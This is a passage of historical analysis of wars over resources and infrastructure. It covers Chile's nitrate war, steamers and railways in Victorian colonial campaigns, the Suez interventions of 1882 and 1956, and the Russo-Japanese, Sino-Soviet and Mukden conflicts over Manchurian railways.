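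The company lobbied for Chilean intervention. *Los empresarios, la política y los orígenes de la Guerra del Pacífico* (Ortega 1984) follows the campaign almost day by day. As early as March 1878, Gibbs's agent in Valparaíso wrote that the company had very influential Chilean shareholders, who would put pressure on the government in Congress if it failed to act. Fierro, himself a shareholder, read his instructions for the Chilean envoy in La Paz aloud to Francisco Puelma, a deputy who owned 6% of the company. In January 1879, the directors agreed to pay newspaper writers for patriotic articles. On 12 February, about 6,000 people gathered in Valparaíso to demand action, at a meeting that Ortega considers part of the campaign.

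Mayo worked from many of the same letters but argues that Bolivia's breach of the treaty was the reason for war and that the company only gave the occasion for it. When the directors asked President Aníbal Pinto to stop the auction, he refused to use force until he knew that negotiations had failed. The company also faced rival lobbying from Melchor Concha y Toro, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, who had a large investment in a Bolivian silver company and urged the government not to support the nitrate firm too strongly.

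The timing partly favours Mayo, since the cabinet acted on the day it heard that Bolivia had cancelled the contract. But the government had prepared earlier, sending its most powerful warship north at the beginning of January and embarking troops at Valparaíso on 9 February. Ortega's case is strongest on Fierro's November note, which turned a dispute over a tax into one over the border when Bolivia was not collecting the tax. Lorenzo Claro, a cousin of Pinto with business interests in Bolivia, thought the note had provoked Bolivia into enforcing the law. He also doubted that the tax broke the treaty, because the assembly had made the tax a condition of approving a free grant.

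In February 1879, Gibbs's representative on the board wrote that the government seemed to be using the company as a sacrifice to give Chile excellent grounds for taking the disputed territory. If he was right, the shareholders had less influence than they hoped, but the cabinet cared more about the land than its talk of treaty rights suggested.

### Economic crisis and national pride

Chile had good reason to want new income. The prices of its copper, silver and wheat had fallen, and servicing the public debt took more than a fifth of the budget. In July 1878 the government had to let the banks stop exchanging their notes for metal to keep the banks from collapsing. Later that year it failed to raise a loan in London. Congress kept delaying taxes on income and inheritance, which the richest families disliked. President Pinto had written in November 1877 that the crisis would get worse unless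 there was a mining discovery or something similar.

Pinto's remark shows that he understood the value of a mineral windfall, but not that he planned to take one from a neighbour. Mayo thinks the crisis made a deliberate war less likely, because Chile could not afford one and might have had to fight Argentina as well. Chile's army had about 2,400 men at the start of 1879, against about 7,200 for Peru and Bolivia together. A government planning to conquer Tarapacá would probably have recruited more soldiers first.

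In Ravest Mora's summary, William Sater puts more weight on the weakness of Pinto's government, which had just given way to Argentina over Patagonia and might have fallen if it had also given way to Bolivia. The Valparaíso speakers and newspapers did connect the two disputes, claiming that weakness in the south had encouraged insults in the north. Ortega instead emphasises that the same government made concessions over Patagonia but stood firm over the nitrate desert, where powerful Chileans had money at stake. Both explanations fit the sequence of events, as does a third, that Bolivia was a much easier opponent than Argentina.

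Without nitrates, the border dispute and the old rivalry do not explain the landing very well. Chile had fought a union of Peru and Bolivia in 1836–1839, before the guano boom, so the three states could go to war over other things. But that union was long gone by 1879, and the disputed desert had little value apart from its minerals. Without the nitrate, Bolivia would have had no company to tax, and Chile probably would not have landed troops.

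Chile's aims also grew during the war. The resolutions of the Valparaíso meeting called for the protection of Chilean businesses and for Chile's rights over the land it had ceded to Bolivia, but did not ask for Tarapacá. Ortega argues that the demand for all the nitrate lands came out of the public campaign and became decisive once the fighting had begun. The occupation of Antofagasta was therefore an attempt to secure an asset that Chileans already worked and that Chile had once claimed. The conquest of Tarapacá fits the model of a classic resource war much better, but it followed from a war that had already started.

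### Why the conquest paid

Peru ceded Tarapacá permanently in 1883, and Chile also took temporary control of Tacna and Arica, further north. Bolivia accepted Chilean administration of its coast in 1884 and formally ceded the coast in 1904, which left the country landlocked. Duties on nitrate exports rose from about 5% of the Chilean government's ordinary revenue in 1880 to about half in 1890. The government gained this revenue without heavily taxing wealthy Chileans.

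The nitrate fields were unusually easy to exploit after a conquest. Few people lived in the desert, and in the Antofagasta district most of them welcomed the Chilean army, so Chile did not have to pay for a big garrison to control a large hostile population. The industry already depended on Chilean workers, food and investment, which came by sea, whereas Bolivia's capital lay in the highlands beyond the mountains. In Tarapacá, foreign investors and engineers were generally willing to work under whichever government protected their property.

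Nitrate extraction needed machinery and some skilled staff, but it did not depend on a network of suppliers that would be lost in an invasion. Chile could also profit without running the works itself. It returned many of those that Peru had nationalised to the holders of Peru's purchase certificates, and taxed nitrate exports. The customers were overseas and could keep buying from the new owner. Chile held nearly the whole natural supply, so they had no other major source until chemists learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air. Oil is usually harder to seize profitably, because wells and pipelines are easier to sabotage and other states have more reason to reverse the conquest.

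Spain had tried something similar on the same coast in April 1864, when its squadron occupied Peru's Chincha Islands, whose guano then supplied more than half of the Peruvian government's revenue. The islands were tiny and almost undefended, and workers could simply shovel the guano into ships. But the Spanish government wanted the islands mainly as security for other claims, including old debts and compensation for an attack on Spanish settlers. Spain returned them in early 1865 after Peru agreed to pay an indemnity.

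The larger fighting came later. Chile had refused to supply the Spanish ships, and Spain's demands for satisfaction led to war in September 1865. A new Peruvian government rejected the settlement and allied with Chile, and Bolivia joined them. The ports along the coast were closed to the Spanish fleet, so it had no nearby base for coal or repairs. It bombarded Valparaíso and Callao in 1866 and then left without the islands. Guano had given Spain a way to put pressure on Peru, but to keep the islands Spain would have had to supply a fleet from the other side of the world. Chile, by contrast, could reach Antofagasta from its own ports in a few days.

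## Steamboats, railways and telegraphs in colonial conquest

During the nineteenth century, steamships, railways and telegraphs made it much easier for industrial states to conquer distant territory. By one estimate, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Much of that growth came from colonial campaigns, which lists of interstate wars leave out.

Historians have argued at length about why Europeans wanted colonies, but Daniel Headrick complained in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that most of them took the means of conquest for granted. He argued that steam engines, better firearms and medical advances helped bring about the expansion of the later nineteenth century by making conquest much cheaper. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to a later book, he calls technology a necessary but not sufficient explanation. He also makes the bolder claim that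 "a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism", because the power to coerce others is tempting. If he is right, having steamers or railways could help cause a war as well as help win it.

In the bargaining model, steamers and better guns can lead to war over quarrels that were once too small to fight over. Suppose an empire wants something worth 12 from a distant ruler, would win a war with probability 0.6, and would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 12 − 10 = −2.8 to the empire, so the ruler can ignore its threats. If the new technology raises the chance of winning to 0.9 and cuts the loss from fighting to 2, war is worth 0.9 × 12 − 2 = 8.8.

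Steamboats, railways and telegraphs need not cause war, because the weaker side can give way. Japan accepted American demands in 1854 after Commodore Perry arrived with steam warships. War breaks out only if the weaker side's ruler refuses, perhaps because he underestimates the invader or doubts that one concession will be the last.

### The Nemesis in China

The First Opium War of 1839–1842 began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton. Britain demanded compensation and better access to Chinese markets, and China refused.

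Large sailing warships could attack coastal forts but could not easily follow an enemy up a shallow river, as the East India Company's iron paddle steamer Nemesis could. The Nemesis was 184 feet long and had two 60-horsepower engines, but it needed only six feet of water when full of coal and less than five with a lighter load. It carried two 32-pounder pivot guns, smaller guns and a rocket launcher.

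The Nemesis reached China in late 1840 and first fought on 7 January 1841, at the forts guarding the river approach to Canton. From 13 to 15 March she took part in an expedition up a channel from Macao that the Chinese believed foreign ships could not enter. The expedition captured six forts and 105 guns and destroyed nine junks, with only three of its men wounded. Canton fell on 18 March. The next year, steamers towed British sailing ships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the fleet could block grain boats on the Grand Canal. China soon made peace. Only about 70 British servicemen died in battle, though disease killed many more. Under the treaty, China had to pay 21 million silver dollars, including 12 million towards Britain's war expenses.

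*Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick, calls the steamboat a major factor in the British victory. That seems right, but it does not explain why Britain went to war. In October 1839 the British cabinet decided to send an expedition, and British forces took the island of Zhoushan in July 1840, months before the *Nemesis* arrived. The quarrel came first, and one British officer wrote that people saw the outbreak of war as an excellent opportunity to test iron steamers.

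### The Abyssinian expedition

In 1862 Emperor Tewodros II of Ethiopia asked Queen Victoria for help against his enemies and received no answer. He later imprisoned the British consul, several missionaries and the envoy who came to negotiate their release. In August 1867 Britain announced a military expedition to free them.

General Robert Napier took 13,000 soldiers, 26,000 camp followers and over 40,000 animals, including 44 elephants to carry heavy guns. More than 280 steam and sailing ships carried the expedition from Bombay. Engineers landed at Zula on the Red Sea in mid-October 1867, built two piers, and began a railway across the coastal plain. Steamship boilers in the harbour produced 200 tons of fresh water a day. The engineers planned about twenty miles of track, but the fortress of Magdala, where Tewodros held the prisoners, was some 400 miles away through mountains. The army had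 to march most of the way, which took three months.

On 10 April 1868, Tewodros's soldiers, many armed only with spears, charged British troops who had rifles, artillery and rockets. Between 700 and 800 Ethiopians and two men on the British side died. Tewodros released the European prisoners, then killed himself on 13 April as the British stormed the fortress. In the whole campaign, 33 British and 512 Indian soldiers died, presumably most of them from disease or accidents.

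Steamships and engineering made the British expedition to Abyssinia possible, but it cost about £9 million, and the historian Harold Marcus counted it among the most expensive affairs of honour in history. Britain took no territory. *The British Expedition in Abyssinia*, a contemporary account by Captain Hozier, denies that any "lust of conquest" lay behind the expedition. Hozier took part and had reason to present it favourably, but the army did burn the fortress and go home.

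Napier also depended on local rulers. By then, Tewodros had only about 4,000 soldiers and had lost control of most of his empire. His rivals agreed to help the British, who bought food and forage with silver coins. Without those agreements, Napier would have had to guard a 400-mile supply line through hostile country.

### Kitchener's railway to Omdurman

In 1896 Britain and Egypt began to reconquer Sudan, which followers of the religious leader known as the Mahdi had taken from Egypt in the 1880s. Macmillan's *Causes of the New Imperialism*, a textbook account, says Britain wanted to protect Egypt, which it had occupied in 1882 partly to safeguard the Suez Canal. An Italian defeat in Ethiopia on 1 March 1896 triggered the campaign. Within two weeks, the British government ordered an advance on the Sudanese town of Dongola, partly to relieve pressure on the Italians.

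The Nile was the obvious route south, but rapids blocked boats and the river made a large bend. The commander, Herbert Kitchener, first extended a railway along the river to Kerma, a total of 216 miles in about thirteen months. He then cut off the bend with a second line across the Nubian Desert, 232 miles from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed. Work on it began in earnest on 15 May 1897. An Anglo-Egyptian column captured Abu Hamed on 7 August, losing 23 men, and the railway reached the town on 31 October. Trains carrying 200 tons of stores could then cross the desert at 25 miles an hour. Unless the engines failed, a journey from northern Egypt that had taken about eighteen days by steamer and camel now took about one.

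In January 1898, the railway brought up a British brigade to meet an expected attack, and in April the army destroyed a Mahdist force near the Atbara river. The track reached the Atbara by July. About 22,000 soldiers then gathered for the final advance, with gunboats on the rising Nile. At Omdurman on 2 September, they faced about 50,000 Mahdists, who attacked across open ground. By the end of the day, some 20,000 Mahdists were dead or wounded, while fewer than 50 men on the Anglo-Egyptian side had died.

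Winston Churchill, who fought in the reconquest of Sudan, put its cost at about 2.35 million Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a pound sterling. Half of this went on railways. Britain and Egypt conquered about a million square miles for roughly a quarter of what Britain had spent on rescuing a few prisoners from Magdala.

The railway also made the army vulnerable. Lord Cromer, who largely ran Egypt on Britain's behalf, worried that some European adventurer would advise the Mahdists to raid the line below Abu Hamed. He thought they could have done it without much difficulty, but they never did.

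The Sudan campaign supports Headrick's bolder claim better than the other two do. Britain first aimed only at Dongola, then extended its aims to Khartoum while Kitchener's railway was advancing, and each stage made the next look easier. But Britain had begun a railway in Sudan in February 1885, from Suakin on the Red Sea towards Berber on the Nile. It laid only 20 of the planned 280 miles, spent nearly £1 million, and withdrew in May. The main differences by 1897 were the route and the government's willingness to persist, as railway technology had changed little.

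### What colonial railways were for

Pratt distinguished military railways from strategic ones in his history of railways in war (reviewed in The Spectator, 1916). A government builds a military railway for war and would consider it worthwhile even if it had no other use. A strategic railway follows a route useful in war but is also meant to serve trade and cover its costs. Pratt classed Kitchener's desert line as military, but after the conquest the government extended the network beyond Khartoum, and it carried gum, cotton and livestock.

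Railways came too late to explain Britain's conquest of India. Britain annexed the Punjab in 1849, and the first passenger line opened in 1853. Officials wanted railways to move troops quickly, which would let them keep a smaller army, and also to carry cotton to the ports and British goods inland. The economist Dave Donaldson found that the arrival of a railway raised real farm income in the average Indian district by about 16%. Districts on lines that the government had planned but never built showed no similar gain, which suggests that the railways caused the increase.

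In the Gold Coast (now Ghana), Britain built a railway inland to reach gold mines and strengthen its hold on the Asante kingdom, whose capital it had occupied in 1896. Remi Jedwab and Alexander Moradi found that farmers near the tracks then planted much more cocoa, which the planners had not expected. So a railway built for control could become important for trade within a generation.

These studies measure how railways affected incomes, crops and towns after they were built, not whether they made war more likely. Testing that would require comparing places an empire could reach cheaply with similar places it could not, including places it left alone.

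### The telegraph in the Indian revolt of 1857

By 1857, more than 4,000 miles of telegraph line connected the main British centres in India. On 10 May, Indian soldiers of the East India Company mutinied at Meerut and set off for Delhi, about forty miles away. The next day, two signallers in Delhi telegraphed the news north to Ambala before abandoning their office. It soon reached Lahore, where British officers disarmed the Indian regiments on 13 May. Lord Canning, the governor-general in Calcutta, used the lines that still worked to ask Bombay and Madras for troops. People later quoted Robert Montgomery, a senior official in Lahore, as saying that the telegraph had saved India.

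Historians now doubt that the telegraph mattered as much in the Indian Rebellion of 1857 as was once claimed. The line from Meerut had gone dead on the evening of the mutiny, so Delhi received no warning by telegraph. The commander-in-chief was at Simla, which had no telegraph office, so an officer had to ride there with the message. Rebels then cut the wires across much of northern India, and British commanders relied on messengers again. London had no telegraph link to India, so the news took about six weeks to arrive. Canning, the governor-general, diverted troops on their way to China by sending letters to Singapore.

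The warning to Lahore still mattered, because a few days' notice let officers act before their regiments heard the news. But keeping the Punjab and recapturing Delhi also required local allies, including Sikh princes and thousands of new Punjabi recruits. The telegraph helped Britain use these forces sooner.

The telegraph could also let a distant politician push a general into a bad decision. In February 1896, the Italian prime minister, Francesco Crispi, sent General Oreste Baratieri a contemptuous telegram about his lack of progress in Ethiopia. Baratieri attacked at Adwa a few days later and was defeated.

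### Adwa and the limits of the advantage

Baratieri had about 17,000 men, and Emperor Menelik II had perhaps 100,000. The Italian columns marched by night through unfamiliar mountains, lost touch with one another, and met Menelik's army separately on 1 March 1896. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, including many Eritrean soldiers. Ethiopian losses were also heavy, but Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

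Menelik's soldiers had modern rifles and artillery, some of which Italy had supplied when it wanted him as an ally. European states tried to keep their best weapons out of African and Asian hands, but they also armed local rulers when it suited them. In 1868 Napier rewarded one of Tewodros's rivals with twelve artillery pieces and about 900 firearms, which later helped the rival become emperor. An advantage in weapons could disappear within a generation if an opponent had money and friendly suppliers.

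Italy went to war without the advantage it thought it had. A government that expects an easy victory may attack even if the technological gap is small.

Disease was another limit. It killed more than half of the Europeans on some early nineteenth-century expeditions into the African interior, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*. Steamers made the interior reachable, but they were of little use until their crews could survive there. A British expedition took three steamers up the Niger in 1841, and fever killed about a third of the Europeans on board. In 1854 a single steamer went up the same river with a crew that took quinine regularly, and all the Europeans survived.

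Terrain also mattered. In a review of Headrick's later book *Power over Peoples*, the Englewood Review notes that weapons which worked in Africa failed in Afghanistan's very different landscape. A reviewer in Connections found the book complementary to *The Tools of Empire*, although it had seemed at first to undermine the earlier work. Headrick also extends the argument to air power, which did not save France, the Soviet Union or the United States from defeat by insurgents after 1945.

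### Whether cheap wars meant more wars

The Victorian Web objects that many of the tools of empire had existed for decades before Britain used them extensively, and that Britain's formal empire grew by about 4 million square miles between 1870 and 1900. If cheap tools alone caused conquest, more of it should have happened sooner. Headrick can reply that some important tools, such as fast-firing rifles, came later, and that steamers were of limited use in the tropics without quinine. This explains part of the delay, but not why Britain gave up in Sudan in 1885 and returned in 1896.

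Expensive conquests also count against the claim that low cost was decisive. Britain took most of India before steamboats or railways could have made much difference. In *Imperialism and Technology*, Headrick attributes that conquest to tactics and organisation more than to weapons. France kept fighting in Algeria although the war was very costly. States sometimes spent a great deal to gain an empire, much as Britain spent £9 million to punish Tewodros.

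In all three British campaigns, the government chose war before the new ship or railway was in place. Ministers may still have chosen war partly because they knew what their engineers could build, and Britain probably would not have sent an army to Magdala without steamships. But Britain fought over destroyed opium, imprisoned envoys and the security of Egypt, and steamers and railways were mainly means of fighting. They probably made possible some wars that governments would otherwise have avoided, especially the advance from Dongola to Khartoum, but the evidence that they were a motive for war is much weaker.

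## Wars over the Suez Canal and the Manchurian railways

States can also quarrel over a canal or a railway, especially when one state operates it in another's territory. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the company that operated the Suez Canal. China and the Soviet Union fought in 1929 after Chinese officials took over a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan began two more wars in Manchuria, in 1904 and 1931, and railways had a different role in each.

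### Why a fixed route is hard to share

A country cannot store passage through a canal, and the next best route may be thousands of miles longer. Imported wheat is easier to replace, because a country can usually find another seller and keep a reserve in case trade stops.

Money alone should not make control of a canal a cause of war. Suppose a canal saves a shipping nation 40 a year compared with the next best route. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that saving is worth 400 in total, and whoever controls the canal could take nearly all of it in tolls. But the two sides can agree on any toll between 0 and 40 a year, so they can divide the saving in any proportion.

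Other parts of the dispute are harder to settle with money. The state that controls a canal can close it to one country's ships while leaving it open to others. A railway can carry troops as well as soybeans, so a government that lets a foreign state run one may be weaker in the next dispute, just as it would be if it had given up a mountain pass.

The builder also can't move a canal or railway once it exists, so the host can then demand better terms, as Bolivia did with the nitrate company. Builders therefore ask for concessions lasting several decades, and sometimes for their own police and soldiers along the route. These protect the investment but reduce the host's control over its own land, so a later government is likely to want to remove them. Someone who buys oil at a port needs no such rights, although a company that owns oil wells abroad has similar problems. Ships also have few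 alternatives to the Strait of Hormuz, but nobody built the strait or holds a concession to run it.

States have often settled these disputes peacefully. The United States agreed in 1977 to hand over the Panama Canal, which it had built and garrisoned, and Panama took control at the end of 1999.

### Who owned and used the Suez Canal

Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former French diplomat, founded the Suez Canal Company in 1858 and opened the canal in 1869. The company was Egyptian in law but had its head office in Paris. Its concession was to run for 99 years from the opening, until 1968. French investors bought just over half of the shares, and Egypt's ruler took 44%. In 1875 his successor, Ismail, needed cash and sold that stake to the British government for about £4 million.

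The Suez Canal shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by about 40%. By 1882 roughly four-fifths of the tonnage passing through it was British. In 1955 nearly 15,000 ships used it, and most of the cargo was oil bound for Europe. An 1888 convention promised free passage to the ships of every country in war and peace, but Egypt kept Israeli ships out after the 1948 war.

### The occupation of Egypt in 1882

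Egypt's rulers borrowed heavily to build railways, harbours and irrigation works, and also paid for much of the Suez Canal. Faulkner explains in *All Sir Garnet! The Battle of Tel el-Kebir, 13 September 1882* that the interest bankrupted the country. After Ismail stopped paying his creditors in 1876, British and French officials took charge of much of the budget. Egyptian officers led by Ahmed Urabi then forced a change of government, with support from people who resented foreign control. British warships bombarded the forts of Alexandria on 11 July 1882, a month after deadly riots there. A British army defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September.

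Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) that Britain intervened reluctantly, to protect the canal from disorder in Egypt. In passages that The Victorian Web quotes, they trace the partition of Africa to the danger of a general Ottoman collapse, and say that the Conservative leaders Disraeli and Salisbury had no ambition to make Egypt another India. E-International Relations' *The British Invasion of Egypt, 1882* sets out to explain why the Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, invaded two years after coming to power, having pledged to end British expansion overseas.

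Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, traces Britain's occupation of Egypt to causes in Britain itself and rejects the idea that Britain went in reluctantly to save the canal. Britain had large and growing interests in Egypt, which both Conservative and Liberal governments had upheld since Egypt's bankruptcy in 1876. British investors, including Gladstone, held a good deal of Egypt's debt, and the Lancashire mills bought its cotton.

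Events at the canal that summer support Hopkins. Ships kept using it during the political crisis. Urabi left it open even after the bombardment, apparently because de Lesseps had assured him that Britain would respect its neutrality. The British seized it in August and landed their main force at Ismailia, about halfway along. The French parliament had refused in July to pay for troops to guard the canal, although French investors owned most of the company that ran it. But French deputies also worried about weakening their army in Europe, so the vote does not prove that they thought the canal was safe.

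Britain's reasons for staying in Egypt may have differed from its reasons for invading. Cromer defended the occupation by arguing that Egyptians were not yet fit to govern themselves, but his argument is better evidence of how officials justified British rule than of what the cabinet wanted in 1882. Once Egypt could pay its debts again, the canal became a strong reason to keep troops there, and the last of them left in 1956.

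Britain used the canal to carry out the invasion. Some ministers may also have seen it as a threatened supply route, but it was not in much danger until the war began. Without a canal, Britain would still have had its interests in Egyptian debt and cotton to protect, though it might have chosen a shorter intervention or left more to France.

### From nationalisation to the Sèvres agreement

In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. A week later, on 26 July, President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the canal company, promising to compensate the shareholders and to spend the canal's income on the dam. The next day the British cabinet accepted that in strict law he was only buying out the shareholders.

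Most of the countries that met in London in August wanted an international board to run the canal. Nasser refused but said he would respect free passage. In September the old canal company withdrew most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through it, but traffic continued under Egyptian management. By mid-October, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, and his Egyptian counterpart, Mahmoud Fawzi, had agreed at the United Nations on principles for a settlement, including free passage and respect for Egypt's sovereignty.

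On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, brought the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, a plan for war. Israel would attack Egypt in the Sinai peninsula, and Britain and France would then occupy the canal, claiming to separate the two armies. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) reconstructs the plot from diaries, memoirs, interviews and the written agreement, of which only the Israeli copy survived. Eden had the British copy destroyed and always denied any collusion.

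Representatives of the three governments met from 22 to 24 October in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris. Under the protocol they signed, Israel would launch a large attack on the evening of 29 October. Britain and France would then tell both sides to withdraw ten miles from the canal, and tell Egypt alone to accept foreign troops at key positions along it. They added this demand so that Egypt could not accept the terms. If Egypt did not agree within twelve hours, Britain and France would attack it early on 31 October.

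### Three motives for attacking Egypt

Britain wanted more than safe passage for its ships. At Sèvres, Lloyd said he thought diplomacy could settle the canal dispute within a week, but he objected that this would leave Nasser in power. He defined the purpose of any joint operation as conquering the Canal Zone and destroying Nasser. On 30 July, a committee of British ministers had already named Nasser's downfall as the immediate objective and international control of the canal as the ultimate one.

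The canal itself was still part of Britain's reason for war. Eden thought that Nasser could now cut off much of Europe's oil and meant to do great damage to British interests in the Middle East. If Nasser was bound to break any promise of free passage, Britain faced the commitment problem from the bargaining model, and removing him was a way to protect the oil supply. But Egypt had kept the canal open for three months while Britain openly prepared for war, which was fairly good evidence that Egypt wanted the traffic and the tolls.

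French leaders cared most about Algeria, where Nasser supported a rebellion against French rule. They believed the rebellion would collapse if he fell, though Shlaim finds no solid basis for this. They also saw him as a new dictator whom they must not appease, and many of them had fought in the Resistance against Germany. The nationalisation gave them another grievance and, more usefully, Britain as an ally.

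David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, was more concerned with capturing the Straits of Tiran than with the Suez Canal. The straits led to Israel's southern port of Eilat, and Egypt had closed them to Israeli shipping. He called them Israel's own Suez Canal. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, had pressed for a preventive war since September 1955, when Nasser announced that Egypt was buying Czech arms. In his diary for 24 October 1956, Ben-Gurion welcomed the chance to act with two larger powers, so that Israel would not stand alone against Nasser while he became stronger.

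Shlaim concludes that Israel faced no serious threat of an Egyptian attack at the time. This counts against a pre-emptive motive but not a preventive one. Ben-Gurion also wanted land, and he asked the allies not to oppose Israel's annexation of eastern Sinai. He told the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, about oil discovered in the peninsula. France agreed during the conference to help Israel build a nuclear reactor, but by then Ben-Gurion had already decided to fight.

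Britain fought to protect supplies that came through the canal. France had other motives for the war, and the canal was mostly a target. Israel used the canal to give its allies an excuse to attack, and fought partly for a different sea route and partly because it feared a shift in power. Without the canal, Britain would have had much less reason to attack. France and Israel needed British bombers to destroy the Egyptian air force and never threatened to act alone, so the joint war probably would not have happened. Egypt and Israel might well have fought each other anyway.

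### The withdrawal

Israel attacked on schedule, dropping paratroops near the Mitla Pass, about thirty miles from the canal. After British and French aircraft began bombing, Egypt sank ships in the canal, closing the route the attack was supposed to protect. British and French troops landed at Port Said on 5 and 6 November. Estimates of Egyptian soldiers killed in the war range from about 1,000 to 3,000.

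By then, Britain was running short of dollars and oil. The United States refused to support the pound or approve help from the International Monetary Fund while the fighting continued, and withheld emergency oil supplies. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. In The Irish Times' *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*, Shlaim says that Britain "caved in" after nine days and abandoned France. The last British and French troops left in December. President Eisenhower also made Israel return Sinai, and Israel completed its withdrawal in March 1957.

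Egypt reopened the canal that spring and agreed in 1958 to compensate the shareholders. British ships used the canal again and paid tolls to Egypt. This was close to the arrangement Lloyd and Fawzi had been discussing before the war, though Nasser might have behaved differently if nobody had challenged him.

### What the Manchurian railways gave their owners

Russia began the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891 to connect its European provinces with the Pacific port of Vladivostok. The shortest route to the port crossed Manchuria. In 1896 China approved a railway there under a secret alliance with Russia against Japan (Zuljan, 2019, *Sino-Soviet Railway War 1929*). The line became the Chinese Eastern Railway. In 1898 Russia also leased the harbour of Port Arthur, on the Yellow Sea, and gained the right to build a branch line south to the harbour.

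A British minister told Parliament that the agreement of 1896 put a Russian company in control of the line (Hansard, 1929). Russians policed the land along the tracks and administered the new city of Harbin. The railway gave Russia a shorter route to its main Pacific port and a reason to keep armed men in a Chinese province.

Japan took over most of the southern branch after defeating Russia in 1905 and created the South Manchuria Railway Company to run it. The company carried soybeans to the port of Dalian and operated the large coal mine at Fushun. The peace settlement let Japan post up to 15 guards for each kilometre of track. These guards, together with the garrison of the leased territory around Port Arthur, became the Kwantung Army.

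### Japan's attack on Russia in 1904

During the Boxer uprising of 1900, Chinese rebels and soldiers attacked the Chinese Eastern Railway. Russia sent a large army to recover it and then kept troops throughout Manchuria. In 1902 Russia promised to withdraw them in three stages, but stopped after the first. Japan feared that Russia would expand next into Korea, which Japan wanted to dominate.

Japan and Russia negotiated for six months from August 1903. Japan offered to recognise Russia's special interest in Manchurian railways if Russia recognised Japan's predominance in Korea. Japan therefore probably did not go to war to capture the railway, though it also asked for the right to extend a Korean line into southern Manchuria. Russia would not give Japan a free hand in Korea and often took weeks to reply. On the night of 8 February 1904, Japanese ships attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur.

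At that time the Trans-Siberian was a single track with a gap at Lake Baikal. A ferry carried trains across the lake in warmer months, but in winter soldiers had to cross the ice on foot or by sledge. Only a few military trains could get through each day. Russia opened the track around the lake that autumn and added sidings so that more trains could pass each other. By the summer of 1905 it had more soldiers in Manchuria than Japan did, even though it had lost every major battle on land.

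The railway therefore contributed to the war mainly because Japan feared it would shift power toward Russia. The Japanese chief of staff's estimate of even odds assumed an immediate attack, and waiting a year or two would have worsened those odds. Russia was also building battleships for the Pacific, so the railway was only part of the shift.

Japan could see both changes coming, and a railway's capacity grows in stages, so in principle the two states had time to make a series of small bargains like those in Powell's model. But a bargain over Korea required Japan to trust Russia, which had just broken its promise to leave Manchuria. Russian railway-building caused similar worries among German military planners in 1914.

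Without the railway, Russia would have had no line to defend in 1900 and could hardly have supplied a large army in Manchuria. Russia and Japan would probably still have competed over Korea, but Japan would have had much less reason to expect a Russian army there. If Russia had finished the line before 1904, Japan might have accepted worse terms or fought with a smaller chance of winning.

### The Sino-Soviet war of 1929

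After the Russian Revolution, the Soviet government claimed the remaining part of the Chinese Eastern Railway. In 1924 it agreed to manage the line jointly with China, but in practice it kept control. Siegelbaum notes in *Chinese Railway Incident* that three-quarters of the employees in 1929 were Russian and that Russians held all the controlling posts. Soviet control was an affront to Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had crushed the Chinese Communists and broken with Moscow in 1927.

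The authorities in Manchuria had been considering action for a while. MacMurray (1929), the American minister in China, reported that some of their advisers wanted to confiscate the railway and others wanted to take it over along with its debts. He also relayed an indirect report that the decision to seize it came from a conference in Peking that Chiang and Zhang Xueliang, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, had attended.

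The Chinese raided Soviet consulates in May and took full control of the railway in July. They dismissed 800 Soviet officials and employees in about a day, according to *Chinese Ousting Reds*, a press report from Shanghai. In a statement in Hansard, the Chinese called the takeover an emergency measure against communist propaganda and denied that it cancelled Russia's interests. The Chinese government may well have feared Soviet agents, but it could have expelled them without taking over the telephones and the trains.

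Diplomacy failed, and the Soviet Union broke off relations in July. Zuljan dates the first limited Soviet offensive to 17 August and the main operation to October. By the end of November the Red Army had routed the Chinese forces. Zuljan puts the deaths at 3,000 on the Chinese side and 200 on the Soviet side, enough to call the conflict a war. The Soviet figure is probably too low, since the official Soviet count in Wikipedia's *Sino-Soviet conflict (1929)* is 812.

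Time reported that the peace terms restored joint management of the railway and required the Red Army to leave Manchuria. The Evening Post's *Manchurian Dispute* (1929) judged that Zhang's government had fully accepted the Soviet terms. Perkins (1929), an American diplomat in China, reported in a telegram that China had won one small concession, which was that the former Russian general manager would not return.

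Both sides fought this war over the railway. Fighting began within weeks of its seizure, and the victorious Soviet Union withdrew after recovering its share, although it could have kept a good deal of territory. The Soviet Union was taking back something it already partly owned, so this was not a classic resource war. Prestige was also involved. In *Truce in Manchuria* (1929), the New Zealand Herald expected the Soviet government to use the railway to regain influence it had lost in the region over the previous two years. Without the railway, the quarrel over communism would have continued, but the two armies would have had little reason to fight in Manchuria.

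The joint arrangement had benefited both sides, and China gained nothing by fighting. Zuljan attributes the decision to Chiang and Zhang's mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was isolated and militarily weak. Walker, in *The 1929 Sino-Soviet War*, also traces the conflict to Chiang's miscalculations. The war seems to have resulted more from misjudging Soviet strength than from an inability to share the railway.

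The Soviet Union later gave up the railway without a fight. By 1933 Japan controlled Manchuria and the line no longer made a profit. Moscow opened talks that year on selling it to Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up there, and the two sides completed the sale in March 1935.

### The Mukden incident of 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army set off a small explosion beside the South Manchuria Railway near the city of Mukden. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The officers blamed Chinese soldiers and took the city by the next day. They had planned the operation without authorization from the government in Tokyo, which failed to stop them. Within five months Japan held all the main cities of Manchuria, and in March 1932 it set up the state of Manchukuo there.

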